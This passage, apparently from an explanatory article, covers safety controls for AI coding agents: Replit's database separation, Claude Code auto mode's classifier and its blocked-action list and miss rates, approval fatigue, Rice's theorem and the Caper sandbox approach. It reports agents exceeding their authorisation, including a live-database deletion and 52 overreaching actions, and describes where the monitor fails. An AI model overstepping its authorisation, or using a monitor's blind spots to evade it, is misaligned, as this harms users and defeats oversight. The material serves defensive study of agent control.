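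Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of live and test databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit now runs the two kinds of database on infrastructure from different companies.

The separation can't be total, because improvements to an app eventually have to reach its users. Replit warns in its documentation that publishing some database changes still takes careful planning to avoid losing data. SaaStr also doubts that the new measures would enforce a code freeze.

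### Auto mode's blocked actions

A second database works well when a company knows which system it has to protect. But a programmer's agent may use dozens of systems in a day, and some of its most useful actions resemble its most dangerous ones. For a long time, Claude Code handled this by asking users to approve most commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of the requests, and many stopped reading them carefully, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026.

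Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative the same month, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The agent can usually read files, and edit those within the project, without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the proposed command. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the contents of web pages, which might contain planted instructions.

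The classifier works from a list of hazards. In March it had more than twenty rules in four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting a project's shared history; deleting cloud storage in bulk; sending internal data outside |
| Degrade security posture | Switching off logs; changing the agent's own permissions |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from an outside source; searching for usable passwords; sending data to a service the user never named |
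| Bypass review or affect others | Releasing software to customers; changing shared resources or jobs that the agent didn't create |

The first group is damage itself, and most of the rest are ways to make damage more likely or harder to notice. Switching off a log does no direct harm but can hide damage, much as removing the fence around an industrial robot injures nobody by itself but leaves people exposed when the arm moves.

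The list has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* named five kinds of blocked action at launch. The current documentation has about 45 entries, some of which Anthropic added with particular software versions. One recent entry covers links to public sharing services where the web address itself contains the data. Most of the newer entries fit easily into the four original groups, so the headings seem more stable than the items under them, as with Microsoft's list of agent failures.

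In auto mode, Anthropic's software suspends any permission a user has granted that is broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic tries to identify these permissions but writes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

### Declaring what is inside

A rule against sending internal data outside can't be applied without a definition of what counts as inside. By default, the classifier's definition includes only the folder the agent is working in and the places where that project's code is already stored. The user has to declare anything else that should count as inside.

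Users write these declarations in ordinary language, as they might for a new engineer. Anthropic suggests naming the company's code repositories, internal websites and cloud storage, along with locations that hold sensitive data and machines that serve customers. Until a user names those machines, the classifier relies on rough clues, such as "prod" in a machine's name.

The declaration plays the same role for the blocked list as ISO's first step plays for a machine's hazards. Leaked data is hard to detect, but it is much easier to detect data being sent to a place that isn't on the user's list. Anthropic notes that uploading the same code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether it goes to a private repository or a public one.

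Some evidence suggests that this context helps more than extra prohibitions would. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, along with rules on how to handle data. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In the part of the test that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before.

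Under most rules, the user can also authorise a blocked action by describing that exact action in a message. For example, Claude may overwrite the project's shared history if the user asks it to "force-push this branch", the technical name for that action, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". Some rules, such as the one against sending secrets out, are absolute.

Restrictions stated in conversation also work, but less reliably. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier will block uploads, but the restriction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. Such a rule would have helped Lemkin, who had only typed his code freeze into a conversation.

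### How often the classifier is wrong

The engineering post reports the classifier's errors on three sets of actions. A quick filter checks every action first, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags.

| Actions | Number | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
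| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Dangerous action let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second row matters most for judging the list. In those 52 cases, the agent was trying to do the user's task but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier let about nine of them through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody noticed later, so it can't show how the classifier handles harm that everyone overlooked.

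The second stage lets through nearly all the harmless actions that the filter would have blocked, but also some of the dangerous ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, the classifier accepted that as consent to overwrite the project's history. A longer list of hazards wouldn't have helped, because this hazard was already on the list and the error was in interpreting the user's request.

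Ji and colleagues tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a computer where other people's jobs have similar names. Across all the prompts, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose requests at the edge of what the user had authorised, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since.

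### Compared with a person clicking "approve"

An error rate of 17% sounds poor next to a careful human reviewer. Anthropic's data from August 2026 suggests that most reviewers aren't careful.

In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

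The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, so the experiment probably somewhat understates how well human approval works. That difference does not as easily explain the decline over a session, which is consistent with what Microsoft's testers found when they wore down human approvers with repeated requests.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was harm such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Much like the impact measures, this scale depends on reversibility and reach, but the model assigned the grades afterwards. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions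 and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm is across all sessions.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would rather run agents that have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

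### Rice's theorem

A classifier with information about the environment and the user's wishes still has to work out what a piece of code will do. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can always do this from the code alone.

Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes the order archive. It doesn't cover questions about the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which any search function can answer. Rice showed that if some programs have a given behaviour and others don't, no checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that behaviour.

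The reason is easiest to see with the archive:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. It can read any program and determine whether the program will delete the archive.
2. Take any program P that only does calculations and never touches a file. Write a new program that runs P and then deletes the archive.
3. The new program deletes the archive only if P eventually finishes. If P runs forever, the deletion never happens.
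4. By checking the new program, the checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Despite this result, a checker can still judge many programs correctly. If it rejected every program it couldn't verify as safe, it would never miss a deletion, but it would also reject many harmless programs.

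The theorem also doesn't prevent a list of forbidden effects from being short and enforceable. No program could recognise, from the text alone, every piece of code that would violate a clear rule such as "The agent must not delete the order archive". But the database can enforce that rule without reading any code, by refusing the deletion when the request arrives.

Claude Code has a similar short list of "critical paths", including the top level of the disk and the user's home folder, and it checks for commands that would delete them. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some of these commands and doesn't replace operating system controls, which limit where a command can write, however the command is worded.

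A time limit also makes the question easier. Running a program for ten minutes on a copy of the archive shows whether it deletes the archive in that time, but no method can determine for every program whether it will ever do so.

### Running the command first

In practice, a checker often fails for the simpler reason that the text it receives leaves out the important part. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out a project's temporary files and rebuilding it. What the command deletes depends on instructions in another file, so it can remove only temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. A checker that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

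The Caper system runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's workspace and records what happens. A model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason, so it can try something safer.

The researchers built 102 pairs of tasks to test Caper. The tasks in each pair had the same request and command, but in one, the command started a tool that destroyed a file it should have left alone.

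| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting effects from the code prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but only with a checker that also blocked most of the harmless tasks. Observing the effects removed nearly all of those false alarms and added about half a second to each command that the model approved.

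Observation also has limits. A program may behave differently the next time it runs, and a model still has to decide whether an effect is acceptable. Wu and colleagues disconnect the copy from the network, because restoring a workspace can't retrieve anything that has left it. Their method therefore suits files much better than messages, since the system could observe an email's effects only by sending it to someone and waiting.

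### Permitted messages

Suppose the castings company now limits its office agent as tightly as it can. The agent's account can't delete orders. The agent can write only to the accountant, the credit agency and customers already on file, and its passwords expire after an hour.

The deletion can no longer happen. The list of unpaid bills can't reach the false auditor unless he persuades someone to add him as a contact. The list could still go to the wrong customer, but the company could prevent that with a rule, like those for the calendar agent, that an email may contain only the recipient's own data.

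None of these limits would have stopped the credit report that closed the machine shop, and neither would auto mode's rules for messages. Those rules cover sensitive details that the user hadn't authorised for that recipient, and comments that trigger other software. They don't cover what an authorised reader does with information they were allowed to receive.

More ordinary messages can cause trouble in the same way. The agent might send a polite, accurate reminder to a customer's shared mailbox. A foreman there might read it, conclude that the company is going out of business and take a job elsewhere, leaving the customer without the only person who could run its largest machine.

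The company could stop the agent from writing to customers at all, but then the agent couldn't collect debts. Willison prefers agents without harmful tools, an approach that works better for an agent that tests code on a copy of a database.

The company could also ask a person to approve every credit report. Since there would be few, the reviewer might check them more carefully than someone who approves commands all day. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, although they may reject plans for being poor rather than dangerous. A reviewer at the castings company would still find the invoice, the due date and the amount correct. Nothing in the company's files mentioned the payment that the machine shop was expecting from its own customer a week later.
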